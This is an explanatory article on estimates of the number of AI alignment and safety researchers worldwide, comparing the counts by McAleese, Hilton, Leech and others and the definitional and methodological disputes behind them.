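# How many AI alignment and interpretability researchers there are, and where they work

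## What counts as a full-time alignment researcher

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and the published figures are informal estimates, most of them made by one or two people. The figures start at about 50 people worldwide for 2020. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimates about 300, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates about 600. Wider definitions produce figures in the thousands. According to the online reference page *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at large AI companies and universities.

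This spread reflects both growth and differences in definition, which writers easily mix up. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on Longterm Wiki, put the number of full-time AI safety researchers in 2025 at roughly 2,000 to 3,500. In 2026, the site's automated source check rated the claim only partly supported. The cited source referred to a few thousand people working on major AI risks, not all of whom work on the risk that AI systems might seek power for themselves.

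Most of the counts cover technical AI safety, meaning machine-learning or theoretical research meant to reduce severe risks from AI. This includes alignment, the testing of models for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. McAleese's 2022 post uses "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably to mean work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. McAleese told a reader that by 2025 the technical list also covered AI security and model evaluations. The figure of 600 is therefore too high as a count of alignment researchers in the strict sense.

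Most counts separately report non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance, strategy and advocacy. This category is even more loosely defined than technical research. In 2022, McAleese put about 100 people in it and included "meta-level work" such as McAleese's own post. The same year, a policy professional writing as Locke_USA guessed that only a few dozen people did relevant, high-quality AI policy work, but said a broader definition of "policy" would give a higher number.

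A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable AI models. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their working week on a subject count as one FTE.

### Four choices behind every count

An estimate can count only work aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, or it can count all work on the same technical problems, whatever its motive. Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people...* (2023) takes the narrower approach. Its figure of about 400 people, technical and non-technical, covers only time spent on work that seems related to existential risk and leaves out research that might help indirectly. One reader objected that this rule excludes many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work that counts, and that it signals to newly concerned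 scientists that they do not belong.

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to put a number on what the narrow rule misses. Leech started from a rough 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated the share of their work that bears on the long-term problem:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives the safety-relevant effort. Since SL multiplies both terms, the result is proportional to it. With invented values of 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the formula gives about 855 researchers' worth of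 work. Raising SL to 20% doubles that to 1,710, and setting it to zero gives zero. Leech also discounted adjacent academic work by 80%, which would reduce the 855 to 171, and warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

SL is also where the critics disagreed with Leech. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and guessed that the dedicated community did around 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. The comparison is a good one if the count is meant to show how neglected a problem is, which is why most of these estimators count. It is less convincing if the count is meant to show how many people have the skills to do the research.

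**Role.** Some technical staff set the direction of research and others build the systems that experiments need. *AI safety researcher career review* calls these two roles research and engineering. McAleese counts both as "researchers", along with analysts. Hilton does too, but excludes engineers whose systems might be useful to safety research but were not built mainly for it. Including managers and support staff would add many more people, as Hilton very tentatively estimates that another 800 work in such complementary roles. Counting only scientists, and not engineers, would also change the totals. In 2022 the Fund for Alignment Research, a non-profit, had four research scientists and five research engineers, while Redwood Research, another non-profit, did not clearly separate the two jobs.

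McAleese's 2022 post first describes its count as including only people who work full time on AI safety, but later describes it as a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Ten half-time researchers would add nothing to the first kind of count and five to the second. The difference is large in practice because the field has many hobbyists. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full time.

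**Students and fellows.** A doctoral student may do much more alignment research than a professor, but may also leave the field after graduating. Hilton excludes people still building their skills, while McAleese includes graduate students and participants in research training programmes. Self-reported expertise does little to separate students from established researchers. At a 2022 conference in Boston for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. Trevor Levin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, looked up the first five in alphabetical order and found four undergraduates and one doctoral student.

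A hypothetical team of ten people, all working in some sense on making AI systems safe, shows how much these choices can change the total.

| Members of the team | Full-time scientists only | FTEs of scientists and engineers | Everyone, by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scientists, full time, worried about catastrophe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 engineers, full time, running those scientists' experiments | 0 | 2 | 2 |
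| 2 scientists, half time, with the same worry | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 scientist, full time on the same problem, to make products reliable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 doctoral student | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 operations manager | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **6** | **10** |

The first two columns apply the narrow rule on motive and leave out students. The team is the same in every column, yet the last total is more than three times the first. By comparison, McAleese's technical total only doubled between 2022 and 2025. Two estimates from different years are therefore weak evidence of growth unless both use the same rules.

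Real counts vary even more than those for the invented team. For 2020, Leech cited the 37 full-time forum authors, about 110 researchers in a review of the previous year's papers, 400 members of an AI safety mailing group (almost all junior) and 778 names in AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. Leech noted that the database had not had a big update since 2018 and listed many inactive people.

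### Where the early figures came from

The figure of about 50 for 2020 comes from an article in Vox, an American news site, and the date is probably wrong. The article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, has the date 21 December 2018 in its web address, as linked in the EA Handbook (2020), and a blog, TheWAY (2018), reposted the text six days later. Levin also cites a figure of "around 50" and assigns it to 2018. McAleese may have taken the 2020 date from a later link to the article, such as the one the Handbook posted in November 2020. Growth from 50 people to 300 by 2022 would be about 2.4-fold a year if it started in 2020, but about 1.6-fold a year if it started in 2018. Neither Levin nor McAleese mentions any list of people or organisations behind the 50.

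For 2021, McAleese links to a presentation that put the number of people working full time on technical alignment at fewer than 100, but gives neither the presentation's author nor its method. 80,000 Hours had also written "fewer than 100" in 2017. New organisations opened in those four years, so the unchanged upper limit looks more like a rule of thumb than a fresh count.

Other estimates came out in 2022 before McAleese's. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in a Twitter thread that there were 100 researchers, based on about ten research groups with about ten researchers each. He put the number for 2017 at about 30. Todd later said that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the latest year of growth. McAleese also cites a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that gave a total of about 150, but doesn't say how the post reached that number.

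Levin's estimate of 100–200 comes from a June 2022 post urging more people to try technical research, and is the only one of the three with its sources listed. Levin combined the "fewer than 100" of 2017, the "around 50" of 2018, a survey in which 430 effective altruists said they worked on AI, and a report that a course on AI safety had close to 100 facilitators. The first two figures were five and four years old, and Levin pointed out that the survey included governance people and that most of the facilitators did not do technical safety research. Levin presented the result as an order of magnitude, and the inputs don't support anything more precise. The estimate is also not an independent check on the Vox figure, because a number of that size was one of its inputs.

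### The dispute over 100–200

Within an hour of the post's publication, Leech called the range "a serious undercount". Leech had counted 300 two years earlier, in a count that was "extremely incomplete", and the field had grown since. Levin replied that the figure in an earlier draft was "under 1,000" and that readers had called it far too high. Levin then went through Leech's entries one at a time.

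The count included 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Levin found an AI safety research group of four. It also included 40 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose website listed nine research staff, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also in Berkeley, which had 24 staff in total. Using Levin's figures for these three organizations would lower the count of 300 by 78.

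With one exception, Leech's explanations concern the choices set out above. The Oxford count had included research scholars because Leech expected their programme to grow, which it did not. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI had included doctoral students. The exception was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the disagreement was about fact. Well-connected people had told Leech that the institute employed many more researchers than its website showed. Zach Stein-Perlman, an intern at the research group AI Impacts, thought the institute's true number was between nine and 40. Stein-Perlman also objected that Leech had counted seven people at AI Impacts, which had never had more than one FTE on technical work.

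Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, found the larger mismatch. Leech's figure of 300, offered as a refutation of Levin's estimate, included strategy and policy people, who Leech had estimated were half the field. Levin's post covered only technical research. Half of 300 is 150, which is in the middle of Levin's range, though Leech's figure was for two years earlier. Shlegeris thought that Leech's numbers had been "way high" in 2020 and still were in 2022, but didn't offer an alternative figure. Leech agreed to defer to Shlegeris, but wanted more information than that the numbers were too high.

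Asked for a current number, Leech guessed that 600 people were "working seriously on at least one alignment project". In the same week, Levin asked for the guess in full-time equivalents, and Leech said 350, calling it a "dumb guess" that should carry no authority.

Three months later, McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers. Todd, who had said 100 earlier in the year, also adopted 300 but said it was more likely to be too high than too low. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay arguing that the field was far too small for its task, called 300 plausible "if we're counting generously".

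## Counts made organisation by organisation

To count by organisation, an estimator lists the organisations that work on AI safety, guesses how many FTEs at each do relevant research, and adds up the guesses. Stephen McAleese did this in 2022 and again in 2025, and his rounded totals were 300 and 600 technical researchers. Both of his posts include the full table, so readers could dispute individual rows, and some who did worked at the organisations concerned.

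### The 2022 count

McAleese used four kinds of source, ranked from most to least reliable: web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers, answers from people who worked there, publications and forum posts scraped from websites, and LinkedIn's staff counts. For DeepMind, McAleese scraped the publications tagged as safety work and counted their distinct authors. For OpenAI, McAleese identified the safety publications by hand and then counted their distinct authors. Counting authors can overcount full-time safety researchers by including people who wrote only one safety paper, and can undercount them by missing those who haven't published.

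For each row, McAleese gave a central guess, low and high limits intended as a 95% confidence interval, and a label showing how much information the guess was based on.

| Technical research, 2022 | Low | Central | High | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, mostly unaffiliated | 15 | 80 | 150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 5 | 25 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 5 | 20 | 60 | Medium |
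| OpenAI | 5 | 20 | 50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | 40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 10 | 12 | 20 | High |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 5 | 10 | 20 | High |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 10 | 14 | High |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 5 | 10 | 15 | High |
| GoodAI | 5 | 10 | 15 | High |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 5 | 10 | 30 | Medium |
| Conjecture | 5 | 10 | 20 | High |
| Sam Bowman's group (New York University) | 2 | 8 | 10 | Medium |
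| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2 | 8 | 10 | Medium |
| David Krueger's group (Cambridge) | 5 | 7 | 10 | High |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group (MIT) | 3 | 5 | 7 | High |
| Aligned AI | 2 | 4 | 5 | High |
| Apart Research | 3 | 4 | 6 | High |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (Carnegie Mellon) | 2 | 3 | 8 | Medium |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (Prague) | 2 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
| Alignment Research Center | 2 | 2 | 5 | High |
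| Encultured AI | 1 | 2 | 5 | High |
| **Total** | **99** | **277** | **558** | Medium |

The three totals are sums of their columns, which makes the range wider than it should be. The true number could be as low as 99 only if McAleese had guessed too high in nearly every row, and as high as 558 only if nearly every guess had been too low. If the errors in different rows were unrelated, many of them would cancel out. Squaring each row's distance from centre to limit, adding the squares and taking the square root would then give a range of roughly 200 to 375. But the errors are somewhat related, because one person applied one definition to every row, so a fair range lies somewhere between these two. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list, and McAleese noted that the true figure could be higher for that reason.

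The largest row covers about 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum and did not work at a listed organisation. They included independent researchers, graduate students, other academics, and participants in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with established mentors. McAleese had first counted authors on the forum, but a reader objected that this counted many people twice, since about half of the year's top authors worked at organisations with their own rows. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in roughly the previous six months and removed those at listed organisations.

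This row makes up 29% of the total and has the widest range in the table. It relies on a single forum, so it omits academics who published on alignment but never posted there. Posting there also doesn't show that someone works full time.

Readers' comments led McAleese to revise other estimates. McAleese lowered the count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 30 to 25 after one reader remarked that many people on its website don't do safety research. The count for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went from 15 to 10, close to Levin's figure of nine.

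The same method gave 86 non-technical researchers, with a range of 41 to 203. The readers objected more strongly to this count, and one argued that an early draft's total of 93 should be about 55 because several of the policy institutes worked mostly on other subjects. McAleese removed two organisations with no full-time researchers and cut the counts for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge from 10 to 4 each. McAleese kept the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, at 10, although that reader had heard that well under 10 of its researchers focused on safety.

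The two tables add up to 363 people. McAleese rounded the technical total up to 300 and the non-technical total up to 100, so the published total of 400 is about 10% higher than the sum of the rows.

### The 2025 count

For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese searched for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that uses a language model to search the web and write up the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data on organisations. McAleese told a reader that Gemini had only helped to find the organisations, and that the staff numbers came from their websites. McAleese also checked LinkedIn and looked at each organisation's publications and the names on them. The final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

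The technical table adds up to 629 FTEs. McAleese marked three of its organisations as closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, Sam Bowman's group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also appears in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation. Without their 25 FTEs, the total is 604. The text of the post gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table beneath it lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

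Two versions of the post are online, with different technical totals. The first version gave a total of 620 active FTEs. It listed Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked whether the two rows separately covered the core team and hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that the repetition was a mistake and promised to remove the duplicate.

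The corrected version has one row for Apart Research, with 30 FTEs, and gives a total of 604. Replacing 50 with 30 should have lowered the total by 20, but it fell by only 16 because the first version's rows sum to 649, not the printed 645. The figure of 604 matches the corrected rows and is the one to use. The last line of the corrected table still reads 645, and the text still mentions 70 organisations, 67 of them active, although the table has 69 rows, 66 of them active.

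Unlike the first count, McAleese's has no low and high limits and no confidence labels. The estimates are rough. Of the 66 active rows, 30 have FTE figures that are multiples of five, and those rows contain 390 of the 604 FTEs. If McAleese had been counting names, only about a fifth of the rows should have had multiples of five.

The staff are also unevenly spread. The ten largest rows hold 287 FTEs, or 48% of the total:

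| Technical research, 2025 | FTEs |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Apart Research | 30 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| MATS | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| Constellation | 18 |

The 38 rows with five FTEs or fewer contain only 128 FTEs between them, so missing a small organisation changes the total very little. If McAleese had missed another 20 organisations of average size for this group, adding them would raise the total by about 67. A wrong guess about one or two of the largest organisations could change the total by as much, and readers questioned the company rows, among others.

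### Why the two totals are not like for like

The 2022 total includes a row for 80 people outside the listed organisations. The 2025 table has no such row and names only two individuals, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, at one FTE each. The second search was also wider, and it found many groups that had existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier table. Sorting the rows of both tables by the founding dates McAleese gives separates these effects. This sorting treats Vincent Conitzer's 2025 row as the same group as the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Conitzer directs.

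| Group of rows | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 bodies active on both lists | 167 | 223 |
| 4 bodies closed or absent by 2025 | 30 | – |
| Other people, mostly unaffiliated | 80 | no row |
| 20 rows new to the list but dating from 2022 or earlier | not listed | 143 |
| 29 bodies founded in 2023 or later | – | 238 |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** |

The 238 FTEs at new organisations are the best evidence of growth. The 143 are much harder to interpret. Some of these people joined after 2022, some were already working but unknown to McAleese, and some were probably among the 80, which included MATS participants and university students. In the extreme case that all 143 were working in 2022 and none was among the 80, the 2022 total would have been 420, and the rise to 604 would be 44% instead of 118%. However, the 2025 count has no row for unaffiliated people, which understates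 growth. If 80 such people were still active in 2025, that year's total would be 684.

The combined headcount of the 17 organisations on both lists grew by a third in three years, but almost all of the growth came from two of them. Anthropic rose from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, while the other 15 together went from 148 to 153. Either those 15 had stopped growing or the guesses are too coarse to show their growth. The estimates for the Center for Human-Compatible AI suggest that coarse guesses are at least part of the explanation. They fell from 25 to 10, but a member of the centre, commenting on the 2025 post, called 10 "a major undercount" and estimated 18 technical FTEs. That would still be a decline, but of 7 rather than 15.

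Wider coverage had a similar effect on the non-technical table. Of its 489 FTEs, 128 are at organisations that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier but did not include in the first non-technical table. These include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each.

### Who is missing, and who should not be there

The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI had a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations. Much safety research happens in places that don't describe themselves that way, especially universities, and the commenter expected this to matter more than the opposite error of counting staff who do other things. McAleese agreed, and said that the post used staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. McAleese gave the example of a language model researcher who is left out of the count but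 divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The commenter replied that the count also left out some researchers who work almost entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation.

In 2024, before McAleese made the second count, a forum user, Vaipan, asked whether anyone had redone the calculation now that so many new organisations existed. McAleese answered that the number of people working on AI safety in academia had probably grown faster than the number at the new organisations, so the true total "could be much higher". University groups account for about 130 of the 604 FTEs in the 2025 table. McAleese said that an "other" category might be added to cover researchers who split their time, but the corrected version of the table doesn't have one.

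The same commenter noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups, and gave an institute in Beijing as an example. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The commenter also mentioned "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities, whose inclusion would depend on the definition used, and asked McAleese to publish the rule for deciding which organisations to list. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese had not come across the ones this reader named and agreed to add them.

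Some rows count people who don't mainly do research. MATS trains researchers. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (listed in the table under a slightly different name) provide offices and run programmes for people who often work for someone else. Together the three have 48 FTEs, or 8% of the total. If the 48 are the organisations' own staff, many are organisers and managers. If they are the researchers who train or work there, some may also be counted in their employers' rows. The same doubt applies to Apart Research, whose number went from 50 to 30 without any published explanation of who the 30 are.

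Overcounting is more serious in the non-technical table. McAleese guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and put the Leverhulme Centre at 25. A researcher at the centre said these people did a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities research, with maybe a quarter of it relevant to the risks from highly advanced AI. That would be about six people, close to the four McAleese settled on in 2022 after the earlier round of comments. McAleese offered to lower the figure, but the corrected post still has 25. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, and couldn't see why the table included DeepMind's governance staff but not Anthropic's.

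A quarter of 25 is a small correction in a total of 500. But applying the stricter rule to every broad institute and government office on the list would remove a large part of that total. The European AI Office alone accounts for 50 FTEs in the table, a tenth of the total, although its job is to apply a general law on AI.

One reader of the 2025 post used McAleese's revisions to try to estimate the net error in the technical total. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and the 2025 post put it above 100. The reader suggested that each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, and that if the pattern continued, the true number was 50% to 100% higher than the present count. The true figure for 2025 would then be between about 900 and 1,200.

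McAleese accepted that the longer list was one reason for the higher figures. Another was a change in the growth model, which now gives each organisation its present size in every year since it opened and so inflates the early years. The revision for 2016 therefore exaggerates how many people the first count missed. The 143 FTEs at organisations that existed by 2022 but were not in the first table are a more direct measure. They equal 52% of that year's total, at the bottom of the reader's range. The 143 is itself too high for 2022, since some of those organisations must have been smaller then. However, it leaves out anyone both searches missed, and the comments about universities and China suggest there are many such people.

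### Counting in 2026

In the spring of 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety, whether through research, policy or training, and to determine or estimate its headcount and annual spending. The work took several weeks and relied almost entirely on public information. The contractor published some observations as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) but left the totals for a formal report by MATS. The notes can still be used to check McAleese's tables, because they give a first-hand account of the method's difficulties and include a few headcounts.

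One of these contradicts a row in the 2025 non-technical table, where McAleese gave the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTEs. According to the contractor, the association is a network of existing Chinese institutions, with no staff and almost no budget. The people who speak for it work elsewhere, so counting both the association and their home institutions would include them twice.

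McAleese's tables omit some organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former member of Congress, had 34 employees, which would make it one of the largest non-technical organisations in the tables. The Alliance for Secure AI Action had a staff of nine. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had an estimated 50 employees and had published little more than a 217-word statement. McAleese's method doesn't suit such a company, because its name and stated purpose would put all 50 employees on the list, but there is no research output from which to judge what they do.

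The contractor also found people who appeared at several organisations at once. One man held a senior position at four of them, so adding up staff pages would count him four times. Ryan (the contractor gives only the first name) explained that the man had long funded many safety organisations, and that funders often become leaders or advisers of organisations they support. Contractors, by contrast, are undercounted, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* points out that the person doing the counting was not in the count. The contractor also found many websites with a statement of the problem, a call to action and no sign of later activity. A search tool that only collects names would list these abandoned projects alongside working organisations.

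Organisations that spend only part of their effort on AI were the hardest to count. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, but many of the projects are unrelated to AI. McAleese had removed it from the 2022 non-technical list because it had no full-time researchers. Non-Trivial, which supports young people who want to work on major world problems, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort to AI risk. A count of full-time equivalents would include a fraction of its staff, although a strict list of AI safety organisations would leave it out. The contractor thought it odd to count a fifth of a general scholarship programme as part of the field, and expected such cases to become far more common.

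Journalists have also used this method, on a narrower set of employers. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) drew on a rough estimate of staffing at generative AI companies and wrote that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred people at most. McAleese's technical table for 2025 has only 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, so Olson's comparison is compatible with McAleese's figures and also with figures several times as large.

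## Counts that combine several sources

A count by organisation depends on one person's list and guesses. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours instead estimated the size of the field in three ways and averaged the results. Hilton's estimate, published in January 2023, was about 400 FTEs worldwide, with about three quarters working on technical research and the rest on strategy, governance or advocacy. Hilton believed there was a 90% chance that the true total was between 200 and 1,000.

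In all three estimates, Hilton tried to count only people who work directly on existential risks, such as human extinction, and to leave out those still in training.

### The three inputs

| Input | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
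| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

Issa Rice began building AI Watch in October 2017. By its own description, the site has "no firm criteria for inclusion". Rice generally added people with some public output on AI safety, such as a paper, a blog post or a substantive comment on someone else's post. Rice also added office managers at AI safety organisations. If an organisation dealt with several kinds of global catastrophe and Rice couldn't tell which staff worked on AI, Rice added all of them. This may be why AI Watch has the highest governance figure of the three.

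For each organisation in the database, Hilton estimated the relevant FTEs from the total number of staff listed, the number listed for 2022 and the number listed as researchers. The database lacks many start and end dates, so people who had left could still look like current staff. Hilton warned that the result would be too high if the database included such people or listed anyone twice, and too low if it was missing data on some organisations.

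The McAleese input is McAleese's 2022 organisation count with small changes to how it classifies organisations. Hilton's mean of 267 technical FTEs and interval of 110 to 552 are close to McAleese's 277 and the 99 to 558 in McAleese's table, so Hilton's interval is too wide for the same reason. McAleese also intended the range as a 95% interval, while Hilton uses nearly the same range as a 90% interval.

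The totals from AI Watch and McAleese are almost identical, at 347 and 348, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because their breakdowns by type of work differ. Governance makes up 44% of the AI Watch total and only 23% of McAleese's.

### The academics in Leech's estimate

The Leech input has more than twice as many technical FTEs as either of the others, and academics probably account for most of the gap. Leech's own headcount of dedicated organisations included roughly 150 technical people. If Hilton kept a similar number, around 400 of the 580 must be academics whose ordinary research happens to be relevant.

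In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated the dedicated community and the academics separately. For the dedicated community, Leech used a headcount and a "top-down" model. The model starts with all effective altruists and narrows them down by interest in AI risk, by whether they work on it directly, and by the share of their time they spend on it. For the academics, Leech used the formula given earlier.

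Leech guessed that perhaps a third of dedicated safety work took place at universities, and counted it with the dedicated community to avoid counting it twice. The academic figure also leaves out industry. Leech cited the AI Index, an annual report on the field, as suggesting that companies published about a tenth as much AI research as universities. A reader who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics objected to leaving industry out, arguing that companies were already spending heavily on making models robust because unreliable models don't sell. Leech agreed that industry was more significant.

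Hilton adapted Leech's figure for the relevant share of academic computer science to the stricter rules, and added an estimate for academics in other subjects. The adaptation is awkward because Leech wanted to measure useful work by people who were not trying to reduce existential risk, and Hilton's rules exclude indirect work. Hilton doesn't say in the post how much the share fell, or whether the adapted figure keeps Leech's 80% discount on academic work.

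Nobody has measured the relevant share. As a rough check, Leech listed nine examples, from about two decades, of academic work that had turned out to matter for alignment. Leech added that dedicated researchers had produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019 alone, and that two of these seemed more significant than any of the nine. Shlegeris replied that this didn't fit with Leech's claim about how productive the two groups were. Leech answered that the nine were only the examples that came to mind, and that a systematic search would find more.

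Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of the risk. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. Those discounts would reduce the 855 researchers' worth of work in the earlier example to about 770 or 17. In a later comment, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

One of Leech's nine examples was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, cited as a group working on relevant problems without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. McAleese's 2025 table lists the same centre as an AI safety organisation with 20 FTEs, which shows how the boundary has moved.

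### Combining the three

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

Together these make 419, which Hilton rounded to 400. The technical share is 74%, or about three quarters.

A geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples. If one person guesses 100 and another guesses 10,000, the ordinary average is 5,050, which is about half the higher guess but 50 times the lower one. The geometric mean is 1,000, which is ten times the lower guess and a tenth of the higher. It is sensible to use a geometric mean for an estimate like Leech's, which comes from multiplying several uncertain fractions, because doubling one fraction by mistake can double the result.

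For the confidence intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Under this assumption, the true number can't be negative, and it is as likely to be more than double the middle value as less than half of it. The interval therefore extends further above the central figure of 400 than below it, running from 200 to 1,000.

Other ways of combining the same inputs give somewhat different totals:

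| Way of combining | Technical FTEs | All FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (Hilton's method) | 312 | 419 |
| Ordinary average | 348 | 458 |
| Geometric mean, with more weight on inputs that have narrower intervals | 276 | 380 |
| Geometric mean without the Leech input | 229 | 339 |

Including Leech's academics changes the combined estimate more than the choice of average does. Hilton's method gives Leech's estimate the same weight as the others, although its range for technical researchers is much wider. The top of that range is nearly 15 times the bottom, compared with about seven times for AI Watch and five for McAleese.

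Three estimates are better than one only if their errors are at least partly unrelated, and these three cover many of the same organisations. Leech's post cites AI Watch among its lists of people in the field, and McAleese's 2022 post links to Leech's, though a link doesn't show that McAleese used any of the numbers. Hilton also reclassified some of McAleese's organisations to make the figures consistent with the other two inputs, so all three reflect one person's view of what counts as direct work. The average also leaves out any researcher who is missing from every list.

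If the errors in the inputs were all unrelated, a rough calculation gives a combined 90% interval of about 250 to 650 people. If the errors all moved together, so that one estimate was too high whenever the others were, the interval would be about 150 to 1,100. Hilton's post states the lognormal assumption but doesn't give the full calculation. The published interval of 200 to 1,000 is closer to the second case, which seems right for inputs with this much in common.

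### A revision, not growth

Until 19 December 2022, the 80,000 Hours website gave a figure of 300, about two thirds of them technical. Hilton had spent three or four hours on that estimate and spent about two days on the new one, which raised the technical part from about 200 to 300 and left the rest at about 100. Hilton said the increase came from a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

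Hilton saw little reason to spend longer on the problem, because the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400, and further work would not settle which judgement calls were right. That is a good argument if the number is only meant to help people decide whether to enter the field, but the estimate is too imprecise to measure growth.

### Support staff and indirect work

Hilton separately estimated that 770 FTEs worked in complementary roles, which the summary rounds to 800. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022 for each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, then used the average ratio to estimate support staff across the field. The 90% interval is 2 to 2,357. The lower limit is not believable, since many individual organisations have more than two support staff. It probably comes from the assumption that the ratio follows a normal distribution,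 which allows ratios so extreme that the estimate of support staff falls almost to zero. The estimate is evidence that support staff may outnumber researchers, but it gives very little indication of how many there are.

The commenter who complained that Hilton's rules exclude research technically indistinguishable from the work they include also had a deeper objection, that researchers don't know which work is most effective at reducing existential risk. The commenter saw little consensus and suspected that some of it comes from an insular community agreeing with itself. If so, a count of people working "directly" on the risk is largely a count of people who intend to reduce it. The commenter also worried that the label encourages an "us-vs-them" attitude, and proposed developing clearer ideas about which kinds of research help and building agreement on them outside the community.

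The 400 can still serve as a measure of intentions, which are what matter for some purposes. But this objection is a reason not to use it as a measure of how much useful research is being done.

### What 80,000 Hours says now

80,000 Hours has since replaced the figure of 400. Its current profile of the problem, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, cites a 2025 analysis that put the total at 1,100, but estimates that there are actually "a few thousand people working on major AI risks". It adds that not all of them focus on the risk that AI systems will seek power. *Safety Research & Resources* attributes "several thousand" to the charity, which is close to the original wording, but also describes the figure as counting researchers at large AI companies and universities. The charity's own passage doesn't say who the people beyond the 1,100 are.

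The figure of 1,100 is McAleese's and combines 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. 80,000 Hours suspects that it is an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. But McAleese said in a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the list covered organisations that focused on safety or made a significant contribution to it. The list includes the European AI Office, for example. The suspicion is still reasonable, because McAleese's search missed many university groups.

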